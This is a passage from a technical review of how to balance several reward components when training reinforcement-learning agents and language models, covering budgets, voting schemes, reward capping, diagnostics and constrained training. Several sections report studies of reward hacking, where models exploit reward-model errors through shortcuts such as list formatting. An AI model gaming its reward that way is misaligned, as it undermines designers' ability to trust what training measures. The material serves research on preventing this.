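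One remedy is to give the answer its own budget. If the reasoning reaches its limit, the model starts a second pass, reads the unfinished reasoning and writes an answer. On a set of harder problems, the separate budget raised accuracy by 12.2 points with 2,048 tokens for reasoning and by 2.2 points with 4,096, compared with a version that took the same first steps but kept a shared limit. The second pass uses some extra tokens, so the comparison slightly favours the separate budget.

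Reserving tokens for the answer helps because the shared budget was not being spent where it added the most value. Without the first few tokens of an answer, the reasoning may be worth nothing, but the model can't know in advance how much reasoning it will need. An answer also takes roughly the same number of tokens every time, so a fixed amount is rarely far off. *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (2025) describes models trained by reinforcement learning with separate limits for thinking and for the solution. Under a tighter total limit, the thinking became shorter and the length of the solution barely changed. Even without a limit, the trained models used 32.1% fewer tokens on AIME and 37.4% fewer on a programming test, with no loss of accuracy.

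### From tasks and phases to reward components

No published experiment seems to have compared fixed and shared resource budgets for separately scored reward components. The closest work divides resources among users, questions, phases or parts of a prompt. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trained agents to spread one budget over the turns of a task. With rewards that took the budget into account, several agents made about 1.9 software calls per turn when the budget was 10 and 1.5 to 1.6 when it was 32. Agents with an ordinary reward made about one call per turn whatever the budget. Training can therefore teach an agent to respond to a shared limit, although in this experiment the budget was shared among turns rather than components.

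The mathematics applies to reward components wherever each component's score depends on its own share of a finite resource, but the measured gains don't transfer as easily. A rollout for one question can't also serve another, whereas the same tokens can serve two components. This makes it hard to tell which tokens belong to which component, and a limit on one may also hurt the other. The phases in ZEBRA also all contribute to one final score, while reward components often conflict.

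In advertising, and in ZEBRA and CoBA-RL, a separate procedure estimates the returns and moves the shared budget to where they are highest. An agent trained on several reward components instead divides its effort as it learned to from the weighted sum, which may favour whichever component is easiest or varies most. In the two-situation example, an agent that learned to put everything into correctness would earn 30 in half of the episodes and 10 in the other half, an average of 20. A fixed 50/50 split wastes effort compared with an ideal agent, but it earns 28.3, much more than this agent would.

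## When does a fixed share for each component help?

Giving each component a fixed share of influence or reward can work better than letting components trade off freely if they have no common unit, if someone can inflate a score, or if a higher score no longer means a better result. A weighted sum works badly in any of these cases because it counts every point in full.

### Votes that don't depend on the size of a reward

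Shelton considers a home entertainment system that chooses television programmes for whoever is in the room. Each resident uses a dial to reward it. Nobody knows how one resident's rewards compare with another's, and a resident who gives rewards twice as large shouldn't get twice the control.

Shelton therefore gives each source of reward an equal supply of votes. Source s puts a share αₛ(x) of its supply into situation x, and these shares add up to 1 over all situations. Within a situation, it divides its vote among the actions, and these shares vₛ(x, a) also add up to 1. The agent then takes action a in situation x with probability

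π(x, a) = Σₛ αₛ(x)vₛ(x, a) / Σₛ αₛ(x).

A source can have a lot of say in a few situations or a little in many.

The simplest version would learn the votes directly from each source's rewards, but it fails when a source leaves. Suppose one resident wants only news and another wants an even mix of news and films. The first votes for news. The second votes only for films, because the average of the two votes is then 50/50. If the first resident leaves, the system follows the second's stored vote and shows only films, even though the second resident wants an even mix.

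Shelton's algorithm stores each source's preferences instead and calculates the votes from them:

1. The agent tries many policies and records the average reward from each source.
2. For each source, a least-squares fit estimates an ideal policy, the importance of each situation, and two constants for the scale and level of the rewards.
3. The algorithm starts with votes that match these preferences. It then repeatedly replaces each source's votes with those that would serve that source best if all the other votes stayed the same.
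4. It stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no source could do better by changing only its own votes.

If all of a source's rewards double, the fitted scale constant doubles too. The votes depend only on the ideal policy and the importance of each situation, which stay the same, so the source gains no control.

The equilibrium guarantees only that no source can gain by changing its own votes while the others' votes stay fixed. It doesn't guarantee Shelton's further claim that no source could do better by lying about its rewards, because false rewards could also change how the others vote.

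### The one-way doors

Shelton tested the method in a small maze with two loops that meet in the middle, at state 5. The left loop has a one-way door at state 1, where the first source gives a reward. The right loop has a one-way door at state 9, where the second source gives a reward. After going through either door, the agent must take a lower passage back to state 5. One move in ten goes the wrong way.

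If the designer added the two rewards, circling one loop forever would be optimal, so the agent would have no incentive to serve the other source. Averaging the two ideal policies would be no better, because they give different directions in all seven states between the doors. The agent would move at random there and spend most of its time near the middle.

Both sources use most of their votes in state 5, where the choice matters to both and they call for different actions. They need few votes in other states, because there they either call for the same action or the choice matters much to only one of them. The trained agent picks a direction at random in state 5 and then quickly completes the loop in that direction, so it collects reward from both sources.

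In another test, an agent carries cargo from a loading point to three receivers, each of which rewards only its own deliveries. Because the agent can't observe whether it is carrying anything, the best policy for a single receiver is to choose at random between the loading point and that receiver. With three receivers, each one's equilibrium vote is 3/4 for its own delivery and 1/4 for loading, which makes all four destinations equally likely. Shelton's agent came close to this equilibrium. When Shelton removed one receiver, the algorithm recalculated the votes and adjusted the policy without further training.

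Both environments are tiny, and the fit assumes that each source has a single best policy. Shelton notes that this assumption would fail in the cargo task if the agent had one bit of memory, because it could use the bit in two equally good ways.

Equal votes also reduce the total reward when the sources' rewards are comparable. Suppose one source gains 10 points from the first of two actions, and another gains 1 point from the second. An agent that adds the rewards always takes the first action and gets 10 points, while one that uses equal votes takes each action half the time and averages 5.5. That loss is worth accepting only if the 10 may be an exaggeration. A source's influence can also still be inflated under equal votes, because a source that a designer enters twice gets two votes, just as overlapping components gain influence under per-component normalization.

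### Unequal shares of influence

A designer may want a robot to prioritize its task over saving energy without working out how many square feet of clean floor are worth a kilowatt-hour. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives each component k a limit εₖ on how far it can move the policy in one update. The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

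In each update, a separate learner for each component first estimates the values of actions under the current policy, which avoids the waiting fault of local Q-learning. The method then calculates an improved set of action probabilities for each component,

qₖ(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(Qₖ(s, a)/ηₖ),

and chooses the temperature ηₖ so that the average KL divergence from the current policy stays within εₖ. Finally, it trains one new policy to match all the improved probabilities as closely as possible.

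Doubling a component's rewards also doubles its temperature, so the probabilities stay the same. A component with εₖ = 0 has no influence. The limit applies to the average over situations, so a component moves the policy most where its values differ most between actions, much as Shelton's sources concentrate their votes. The method found every policy on the Pareto front in a standard benchmark and outperformed weighted sums on several simulated robot tasks.

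However, a component still gets its full share of influence even when its values hardly differ between actions, because a low temperature magnifies small differences. Those differences may be noise, as with per-component normalization.

*FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) trains a text-to-speech model by assigning each training prompt at random to one reward component. The designer sets the probabilities, and so each component's share of influence. All rollouts in a group are scored only on their prompt's component, so differences in scale between components don't matter. But a rollout isn't penalized for doing badly on the other components, so the model must learn from other prompts to balance the components.

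### One reward shared among the successes

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fixes the total reward for each prompt. It subtracts the lowest reward in a group of G rollouts from every reward in the group, then divides each difference by the sum of the differences, so that the new rewards add up to 1. It then subtracts their average, 1/G, from each. It skips prompts whose rollouts all score the same.

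When an answer is simply right or wrong and k of the G answers are right, each right answer earns 1/k. For groups of eight, the advantages are:

| Right answers | Budgeting: right / wrong | Gap | GRPO: right / wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 / −0.13 | 1.00 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 3.02 |
| 2 | 0.38 / −0.13 | 0.50 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 2.31 |
| 4 | 0.13 / −0.13 | 0.25 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 0.02 / −0.13 | 0.14 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 3.02 |

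GRPO separates right from wrong answers as strongly on questions the model nearly always solves as on questions it rarely solves, while budgeting separates them most when successes are rare.

This creates diminishing returns, because every additional right answer takes part of a fixed total from the others. Jia and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards and before clipping, the average update follows an objective whose slope is

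(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)) / p,

where p is the probability of a right answer. With eight rollouts, the slope is 5.2 at p = 0.1, 2.0 at 0.5 and 1.1 at 0.9. Raising the success rate on a hard question from 10% to 11% is therefore worth almost five times as much as raising it on an easy one from 90% to 91%. Under the ordinary average reward, both gains are worth the same.

Jia and colleagues added budgeting to six training methods and tested the models on four sets of mathematics problems and one of physics problems. With Qwen3-8B, GRPO's average score rose from 59.9% to 66.5%. The average for GRPO without the standard deviation rose from 60.1% to 63.3%, which is a cleaner comparison because budgeting changes only the division by the sum of the gaps. With Llama3.2-3B, counting a problem as solved if any of eight answers was right, the average rose from 19.8% to 23.9% for GRPO and from 24.7% to 30.5%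 for GRPO without the standard deviation. The other four methods gained between 2.9 and 4.9 points.

These results are consistent in direction, but each comparison rests on one training run. The largest gains on AIME, 10 points, amount to three problems out of 30. The Qwen scores on AIME also all correspond to whole numbers of problems, which is odd because Jia and colleagues describe them as averages over eight answers per problem.

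Further experiments tested the common view that training stalls because the model's answers become too uniform. Rewarding variety for the first 500 steps made the answers more varied but did not raise final accuracy. Budgeting raised accuracy while usually making the answers less varied.

For right-or-wrong rewards, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had already derived the same advantages by maximizing the logarithm of the success rate p, whose slope is 1/p. It reports better results than GRPO on all the models and tasks it tested. But a fixed number of rollouts only approximates the logarithm. According to a formula in *SERA* (2026), the update with eight rollouts has 7% of the intended strength on a question with a 1% success rate, because most groups contain no success. *SERA* therefore assigns more rollouts to such questions without increasing the total number of rollouts.

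### A budget per prompt is not a budget per component

Reward budgeting divides reward among the attempts at one prompt, not among correctness, brevity and format. If a designer first adds the components and then applies the budget, each rollout's advantage is

Aⱼ = (Sⱼ − mean(S)) / Σᵢ(Sᵢ − min(S)),

where S is the weighted total. Within a group, this is GRPO's advantage multiplied by a positive constant, so, as with CorrGRPO, the component with the widest spread still dominates.

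A designer could instead give each component its own budget on every prompt, though Jia and colleagues did not test this. Separate budgets would reduce one problem with per-component normalization. In the earlier example with 16 answers, normalization ranked a correct answer with a bad format far below wrong answers in the right format. Separate budgets would rank the correct answer above the wrong ones, with a score of 0 against about −0.06 for each wrong answer.

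Graded scores would still be a problem because an answer that scores 0.71 when all the others score 0.70 would get the entire budget. Jia and colleagues' experiments used mostly right-or-wrong rewards, so they give little evidence about graded ones.

### Rewards that level off

Capping a component's reward helps most when the score comes from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which answer people prefer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimization can lead an agent to systematically exploit small errors in such a model. The survey treats limiting and reshaping the reward as one family of remedies.

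Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the usual assumption that the difference between two answers' scores determines how likely people are to prefer one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

They choose a reference answer that is good enough and replace the raw score r with

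u = log σ(r − r_ref),

the logarithm of the probability that people prefer the new answer to the reference. Well below the reference, u rises by almost one point for each point of r. Above it, u quickly levels off towards zero.

Suppose people prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. The raw scores differ by 2.3. With a penalty of strength 1 for departing from the original model, the best policy under the raw score multiplies the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's by 10. Under the transformed score, it multiplies that ratio by only 1.01. People would hardly notice the difference between the answers, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

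The transformation also discourages the agent from neglecting a component. Take two answers with these probabilities of beating a reference:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum of raw scores | Probability of beating both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.4 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.4 | 0.45 |

The raw sums are equal because a very high harmlessness score makes up for poor helpfulness. Adding the transformed scores is the same as multiplying the probabilities, and that product is 1.8 times as large for the balanced answer. This assumes that people judge the two qualities of a given answer independently.

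Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on both qualities and compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. The transformed sum produced more answers that beat the starting model's median on both qualities. It was ahead even when training had changed the model little. Such models rarely exploit the reward, so better balance explains at least part of the gain. When applied to one quality at a time, the transformation also reduced shortcuts, such as writing everything as a list or telling the user to see a therapist. A larger model judged the combined test, but it was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models and may share some of their errors.

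The reference score now acts as a weight. If the designer lowers the reference for helpfulness, that component levels off sooner and training concentrates on harmlessness. A badly chosen reference can undo the benefit. When Wang and colleagues used zero for every prompt, the model did worse than with raw scores. For helpfulness alone, they recommend a reference score that only about 15% of the original model's answers exceed.

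### How much of the gain comes from stability?

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways to limit a single reward. Their own method uses σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm, so the reward stays between 0 and 1. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for one pass through the data. A judge then compared its answers with those of the starting model, adjusting for length:

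| Reward | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score limited to one standard deviation around its mean | 0.0% |
| Wang and colleagues' transformation | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Fu and colleagues' method | 70.8% |

The starting model would score 50%, so training on the raw score destroyed the model. The limit around the mean failed just as badly. If the mean rises as the model exploits the reward, so does the limit. A fixed ceiling worked better, and in separate runs, lowering it reduced the exploitation.

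But limiting the reward did little to improve the best model from each run. It mainly kept the model good for longer, so the developer didn't have to stop training at exactly the right time. The method also helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, than with PPO, and one of four base models did not collapse even with the raw score. Fu and colleagues infer that much of the benefit comes from stabilizing the critic, which has trouble predicting very large rewards.

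GRPO's division by the standard deviation is another possible explanation. Suppose four answers score 5, 5, 5 and 6 above the reference. After the transformation, they earn 0.993, 0.993, 0.993 and 0.998. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this negligible difference, so the last answer gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as with raw scores. Normalizing each component separately would also cancel the effect of a gradual ceiling, but not that of a hard ceiling, because all answers above a hard ceiling get exactly the same reward.

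### Thresholds for combined reward models

When a reward has several components, each may stop being informative at a different point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by training GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One component measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text metrics in place of human judgment.

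When training used either component alone, the evaluation score first rose and then fell. The component's value at that peak is called its proxy point. The best pair of values differed from the separate proxy points because the components are correlated, so improving one also changes the other. Thresholds based on the joint pair gave better results than thresholds found separately. A designer who tests each reward model by itself can therefore set the wrong thresholds. Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem either, since the components may pass their proxy points at different times.

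Moskovitz and colleagues' most successful method adjusts the weights during training to hold each component at its threshold while keeping the model as close as possible to the original. It beat a fixed weighted sum and remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. A version that only required each component to reach its threshold did slightly worse, and its intent score drifted past the proxy point. Maximizing the weighted sum with only a ceiling on each component also did worse, which they attribute to unstable training.

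Finding the thresholds took ten training runs and repeated checks against the evaluation metric. Wang and colleagues describe this dependence on a trusted measure as a limitation. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried searching for thresholds within a single run, which used much less computation but sometimes found a pair that was only locally best. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a learned reward model by estimating the proxy point several times and using the most conservative estimate.

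### What a ceiling wastes

Capping a component's score while it is still informative gives up real improvements. Moskovitz and colleagues found that thresholds 10% too low made the model improve faster at first but level off at a lower evaluation score. Thresholds 10% too high also gave worse results, because training pushed the components past the point where they were useful.

The square-root example shows what is at stake. Suppose the designer caps the contribution of correctness, 3√e₁, at 15. The agent reaches the cap with 25 units of effort and puts the other 75 into format. Whether this helps depends on what the correctness score means above 15:

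| Division of effort | Value if the score stays accurate | Value if real correctness stops improving at 15 |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling, 90/10 | 31.6 | 18.2 |
| Ceiling at 15, 25/75 | 23.7 | 23.7 |

The ceiling loses 8.0 in the first case and gains 5.5 in the second, so it is worth having only if the designer is at least 59% sure that the score fails above 15. If real correctness would fall beyond that point, as it did for the conversation model's evaluation score, less confidence would be enough.

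## How can misallocation be measured?

The total reward can't show how an agent divided its effort. In the square-root example with weights 3 and 1, an agent that puts all 100 units into correctness earns 30, and so does one that splits them 64/36. The best division is 90/10, so the first agent should move effort towards format and the second towards correctness. The total can also keep rising even when the designer's formula has the wrong weights, because it is calculated from that formula. To find misallocation, a designer has to look at the agent's choices, the training updates, the returns to extra effort, and the formula itself.

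### Which components influence the agent's choices

MacGlashan and colleagues train a separate value estimate for each component, all for the same policy. They then measure a component's influence by how much the agent's action would change without it. An exact answer would require retraining the agent without each component in turn, so they approximate it with a single step of policy improvement. Up to a constant factor, the influence of component k is

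Iₖ = ‖∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ₋ₖ(s, a)‖,

where Q is the total value, Q₋ₖ is the total without component k, and the gradient is the direction in which a small change to action a raises the value fastest. Because the component values add up to the total, the difference is just the gradient of component k's own weighted value. A component that will pay 100 points whatever the agent does therefore has no influence, while one that pays between 1 and 3 points depending on the action may decide what the agent does.

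MacGlashan and colleagues usually report each component's share of the total influence, which is not its share of effort. If two components compete and the agent has found the best division of effort, their gradients cancel, so each has half the influence. In the square-root example, the shares of influence are 50/50 when effort is split 90/10, which is the best division, and 75/25 when effort is split evenly.

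The method exposed several design faults. In one simulation, a two-legged robot earned reward for moving forward over obstacles and lost reward for falling. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for progress, and the robot often stood still. To check this diagnosis, MacGlashan and colleagues started the weight on falling near zero and raised it to its full value during training. The robot then made significantly more progress early on.

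In Lunar Lander, an agent must land a spacecraft gently. Besides rewards for landing and penalties for crashing and using the engines, it receives shaping rewards, which guide it towards good behaviour before it achieves any result. The shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity had a large influence throughout training, which suggests that the agent relied too much on them. Several other reward components never had much influence.

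A third fault, unrelated to the weights, was that the agent predicted the landing reward incorrectly just after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before giving this reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait. Giving the agent the length of time it had been motionless improved the predictions.

Component values describe only the current policy, so they can't be used to predict what the agent would do after retraining with other weights. They can also be wrong. For example, the agent sometimes predicted a positive value for the crash component, which can only be zero or negative. The influence measure needs estimates of the value of each action, which GRPO does not learn.

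### Explaining a single decision

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) uses component values to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. For each component, the method subtracts the other action's value from the preferred action's. Suppose the differences are +4, +3, +1, −5 and −1. The disadvantages add up to 6, so the shortest sufficient explanation includes the advantages of 4 and 3, which together outweigh them. It also includes the disadvantage of 5, which shows why the advantage of 4 would not have been enough alone.

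Juozapaitis and colleagues found that shaping rewards determined nearly all the agent's decisions in Lunar Lander. Near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the agent chose its actions because of the rewards for velocity and distance.

Component values also explained a failure of local Q-learning, which trains each learner as if it will control all later actions. In a small grid, the agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The component values showed that the gold learner was still counting gold elsewhere, which the agent would lose the chance to collect by taking the treasure, since that would end the episode. The values correctly explained the agent's choice but did not predict its reward, because it never went for the gold.

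Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether such explanations help people without special training. After screening, 127 participants judged which of two reward components each agent preferred in a driving game, and 159 did the same for agents in Ms. Pac-Man. Bar charts of the component values significantly improved their answers in both games.

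Participants still found the task hard when an agent's preferences were close in strength. One driving agent, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants who saw bar charts for the most important moments identified its preferences 55% of the time, compared with 18% for those who saw only videos of randomly chosen moments. The evidence from Ms. Pac-Man is less independent, because Septon and colleagues determined the agents' true preferences partly from the same component values that the charts showed.

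Their Ms. Pac-Man agents also show that the size of a reward is not a reliable guide to an agent's priorities. With a weight of 1 on every component, an ordinary pill was worth 1 point, a power pill 5 and a ghost at least 20. But the agent concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze contains so many of them.

All these methods need separately recorded rewards. If only the total is available, an agent can sometimes learn to split it into components, as Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*. In a submarine game, one learned component mostly captured rescuing divers and refilling oxygen, and the other captured shooting sharks.

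### Which differences reach the update

An agent can learn only from differences that remain in the advantages. *LightningRL* (Hu et al.) defines the collapse ratio as the share of rollout pairs within a group whose advantages differ by less than a small threshold. In the earlier example with four answers, GRPO gave advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. One of the six pairs is tied, so the collapse ratio is 17%. Per-component normalization gives those answers advantages of 1, −0.41, 0.41 and −1 before any rescaling over the batch, so the ratio falls to zero.

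Hu and colleagues found that per-component normalization substantially reduced the collapse ratio on school mathematics problems. Their full method reached 90.3% accuracy and generated 5.58 tokens per step, compared with 85.3% and 4.96 tokens without this normalization. But the experiment doesn't show that fewer ties caused the improvement, because normalization also changes how much each component influences the update.

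The correlation between each component and the advantage is a better test of balanced influence than the collapse ratio, which can be low even when the components' influence is unbalanced. Normalization can also reduce the ratio by magnifying noise. Some ties are correct, since a designer may value a long correct answer and a short wrong one equally.

### Testing marginal returns

An evaluator can test whether a division is efficient by moving a little effort from one component to another and checking whether the value rises. In the square-root example, the marginal return to correctness at a 50/50 split is three times that of the other component, so moving one unit of effort to correctness raises the value by 0.14. At the best division of 90/10, moving one unit in either direction lowers the value by less than 0.005.

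For a language model, the evaluator could extend or shorten the reasoning by a few hundred tokens and record the change in every reward component. The evaluator would then weight these changes, either with the formula's weights to check whether training found the formula's best division of effort, or by the designer's real priorities to also check whether the formula is wrong.

Small changes in success rate are hard to detect. If a model succeeds about half the time, the difference in success rate between two sets of 800 independent rollouts has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Reducing that to half a point takes 20,000 rollouts in each set, though using the same questions in both sets usually reduces the number needed.

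An evaluator who tests only small shifts can also miss a better division. In the earlier example of two tasks that each yield nothing below 60 units, moving one unit away from a 50/50 split changes nothing. The benefit of giving one task more appears only after moving at least ten units. The evaluator should therefore try some large shifts too.

A designer can also change a weight slightly and retrain. Suppose the designer lowers the weight on correctness from 3 to 2.8. In the square-root example, the best division moves to about 89/11, the correctness score falls by 0.07 and the format score rises by 0.20. The agent gains about 2.9 points of format for each point of correctness it loses. A designer who values a point of correctness at 3 points of format should keep the original weight. If both scores had risen instead, the original policy would have fallen short of the Pareto front because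 of a problem in training. The weight sweep by Liu and colleagues was a coarser version of this test.

### Telling difficulty from neglect

A low score on one component does not prove that the agent neglects it. Suppose two components have equal weights, and e units of effort earn √e on the easy one but only 0.2√e on the hard one. With 100 units, the best division gives about 96 to the easy component and 4 to the hard one, for scores of 9.8 and 0.4. An even split would more than triple the hard component's score, but the total would fall from 10.2 to 8.5.

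The marginal-return test separates the two explanations, but only for the agent's current abilities. If more effort on the hard component would raise its weighted score by more than it would lower the rest of the total reward, the agent is neglecting that component. But an agent that never learned to use extra tokens well will gain nothing from them, even if the component is learnable. The evaluator can check for this by training another agent on that component alone. If the second agent also scores low, the component is probably too hard for this kind of agent and training method. A much higher score shows that improvement is possible, but not that it is worth the loss on other components.

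### What hypervolume measures and hides

Researchers who train agents for many weights often report hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that a set of policies dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. With two components, each policy covers the rectangle between the reference point and its average returns, and the hypervolume is the total area covered, counting any overlap once. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, estimates hypervolume by rescaling all returns to between 0 and 1, drawing 200,000 random points and calculating the share that at least one outcome dominates.

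A larger hypervolume generally means that the policies reach further or cover more trade-offs, and a set that completely dominates another always has the larger volume. But when neither set dominates, the result can depend on the reference point. The policies from the earlier example of a dented front illustrate this:

| Reference point | Area covered by (10, 0) and (0, 10) | Area covered by (4, 4) |
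|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 16 |
| (−1, −1) | 21 | 25 |
| (−10, −10) | 300 | 196 |

The policies are the same in every row, but the compromise scores higher than the extremes in the first two and lower in the third. Hayes and colleagues note that the choice of reference point may be arbitrary and recommend measures based on what the user values. Someone who will use only one policy, like most language model users, also has little reason to care how much area a whole set covers.

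Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether an agent responds to its weights. An agent can ignore the weights entirely and still score well, as de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. Suppose an agent returns (0, 10) when one user puts 90% of the weight on the first component, and (10, 0) when another puts 90% on the second. Its hypervolume is the same as if it had followed the weights, but each user gets a weighted value of 1 instead of 9.

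Another common measure, expected utility, averages the weighted sum over many sets of weights. It detects the same fault if it uses the policy the agent chose for each set of weights, but not if it uses the best available policy. De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose checking the rank correlation between each component's weight and its return. In the example, the correlation is −1 because raising a component's weight lowers its return. A correlation of 1 would show that a component's return rises with its weight, though all the agent's policies might still be poor.

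In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) measure how many trade-offs an agent has stopped serving with abandoned preference mass, the share of possible weights for which the agent achieves less than 90% of a baseline's value. They used it to study a training shortcut that replaces the weights an agent was asked to follow with the trade-off it achieved. For example, if a hopping robot shuffles forward and falls over, training treats that shuffle as what the user wanted.

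The shortcut made results worse in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and environment and better in one. The abandoned share tracked the harm well, correlating at −0.73 with the change in performance, while a count of distinct trade-offs correlated at +0.40. Mixing the requested weights back in restored 16 of the 19 cases and cut the abandoned share from 69% to 6%. Bonin and colleagues acknowledge that the abandoned share and expected utility come from the same returns, so their agreement does not independently establish the cause.

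### Does the reward encode the intended trade-off?

A designer can test a reward formula before training by checking whether it correctly ranks outcomes whose order is obvious. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to nine published rewards for self-driving cars by estimating the total reward for finishing a trip, crashing halfway and staying parked. Seven of the nine gave a higher total for crashing than for staying parked. One gave about a point per metre and subtracted almost nothing for a collision, so crashing halfway through a one-kilometre trip earned 501 points and staying parked earned 0.

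The other two rewards ranked the outcomes correctly, so Knox and colleagues tested how much risk they would accept. An indifference point is the probability p of finishing the trip at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

G(parked) = p · G(finished) + (1 − p) · G(crashed),

where G is the total reward. In their illustration, the totals are −5 for staying parked, 10 for finishing and −10 for crashing, which gives p = 0.25. The agent would therefore rather drive than stay parked even if it crashed on almost three trips out of four. If each trip is one kilometre and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 0.83 km. To demand 1,000 km between crashes, the designer would have to lower the total for a crash from −10 to about −15,000.

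The two driving rewards had indifference points of one crash every 0.11 km and every 1.02 km. Even the stricter threshold allows about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Knox and colleagues had to assume details such as trip lengths and speeds, but reasonable changes to these would not close such a large gap. One of the seven rewards that favoured crashing came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

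A large crash penalty can teach an unskilled agent never to move, so a designer might defend a small one. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true level as the agent improves. The final reward then still expresses the intended trade-off.

The same test works for language models. If a designer would never accept a short wrong answer in place of a long correct one, they can reject equal weights on correctness and length without training a model.

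### Trial and error with 30 practitioners

All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had designed their rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied the consequences in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its real task is to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. The reward has four values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

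Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning under different settings and ranked them by how well the agents did the real task. The rankings from different settings were almost unrelated. For instance, the rank correlation between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07. A reward that produces a good division of effort under one training setup may therefore fail under another.

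They then asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Sixteen of them (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the real task in at least one layout of the grid. Most of the rewards worked when food and water were close together but not when they were in opposite corners.

A common cause was that participants scored how good each state seemed without considering how the rewards would add up. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the order of the scores looks sensible. The agent puts all its effort into avoiding thirst, which was only a means to eating.

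Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted their reward to their training setup. Each of the 15 had tried another reward that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 on the real task with a standard algorithm, while the submitted one scored 1,031. The 68% figure may overstate the problem, because participants competed for a bonus based on their own algorithm and settings, not on how well the reward worked with others.

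The study could detect these failures only because it had a measure of the real task that was separate from the rewards. Total reward would have been useless for comparing participants, since doubling all four numbers doubles the total without changing the best policy. A designer needs a similar measure that plays no part in training, because an agent trained on it could learn to exploit its errors. If the designer uses that measure to choose the weights, they may also fit its errors, so the final check should use a measure that influenced neither the training nor the choice of weights. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that such a measure can be hard to specify for tasks more complex than eating and drinking in a grid.

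## Can training adjust the weights itself?

Choosing weights by trial and error takes a full training run for every guess. Several methods adjust the balance during a single run instead. Constrained training raises the weight on a component until its score reaches a threshold. Scheduled weighting changes the weights as the agent learns, and gradient methods alter the updates when two components conflict. All of them use the scores the designer supplies, so none can give weight to a quality that no component measures.

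### Thresholds instead of weights

In constrained training, the designer picks one component to maximize and sets a threshold for each of the others. It may be easier to say that 95% of answers must have the right format than to say how many points format is worth. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, express each threshold as a limit dₖ on a cost, such as the share of badly formatted answers. The Lagrangian combines the reward and the costs:

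L = J − λ₁(C₁ − d₁) − … − λₙ(Cₙ − dₙ),

where J is the average reward on the maximized component and Cₖ is the average of cost k. Training changes the policy to raise L, and then adjusts each multiplier λₖ:

λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η(Cₖ − dₖ)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier acts as a weight that rises while the cost is above its limit and falls while the cost is below it.

Take the square-root example again, with 100 units of effort and a contribution of 3√e₁ from correctness. Instead of giving format a weight of 1, the designer now requires a format score √e₂ of at least 5. The multiplier starts at 1 and η is 0.5. If the agent finds the best division for the current multiplier before each update, the first four updates are:

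| Update | Multiplier | Effort on correctness / format | Format score | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 90 / 10 | 3.16 | 1.92 |
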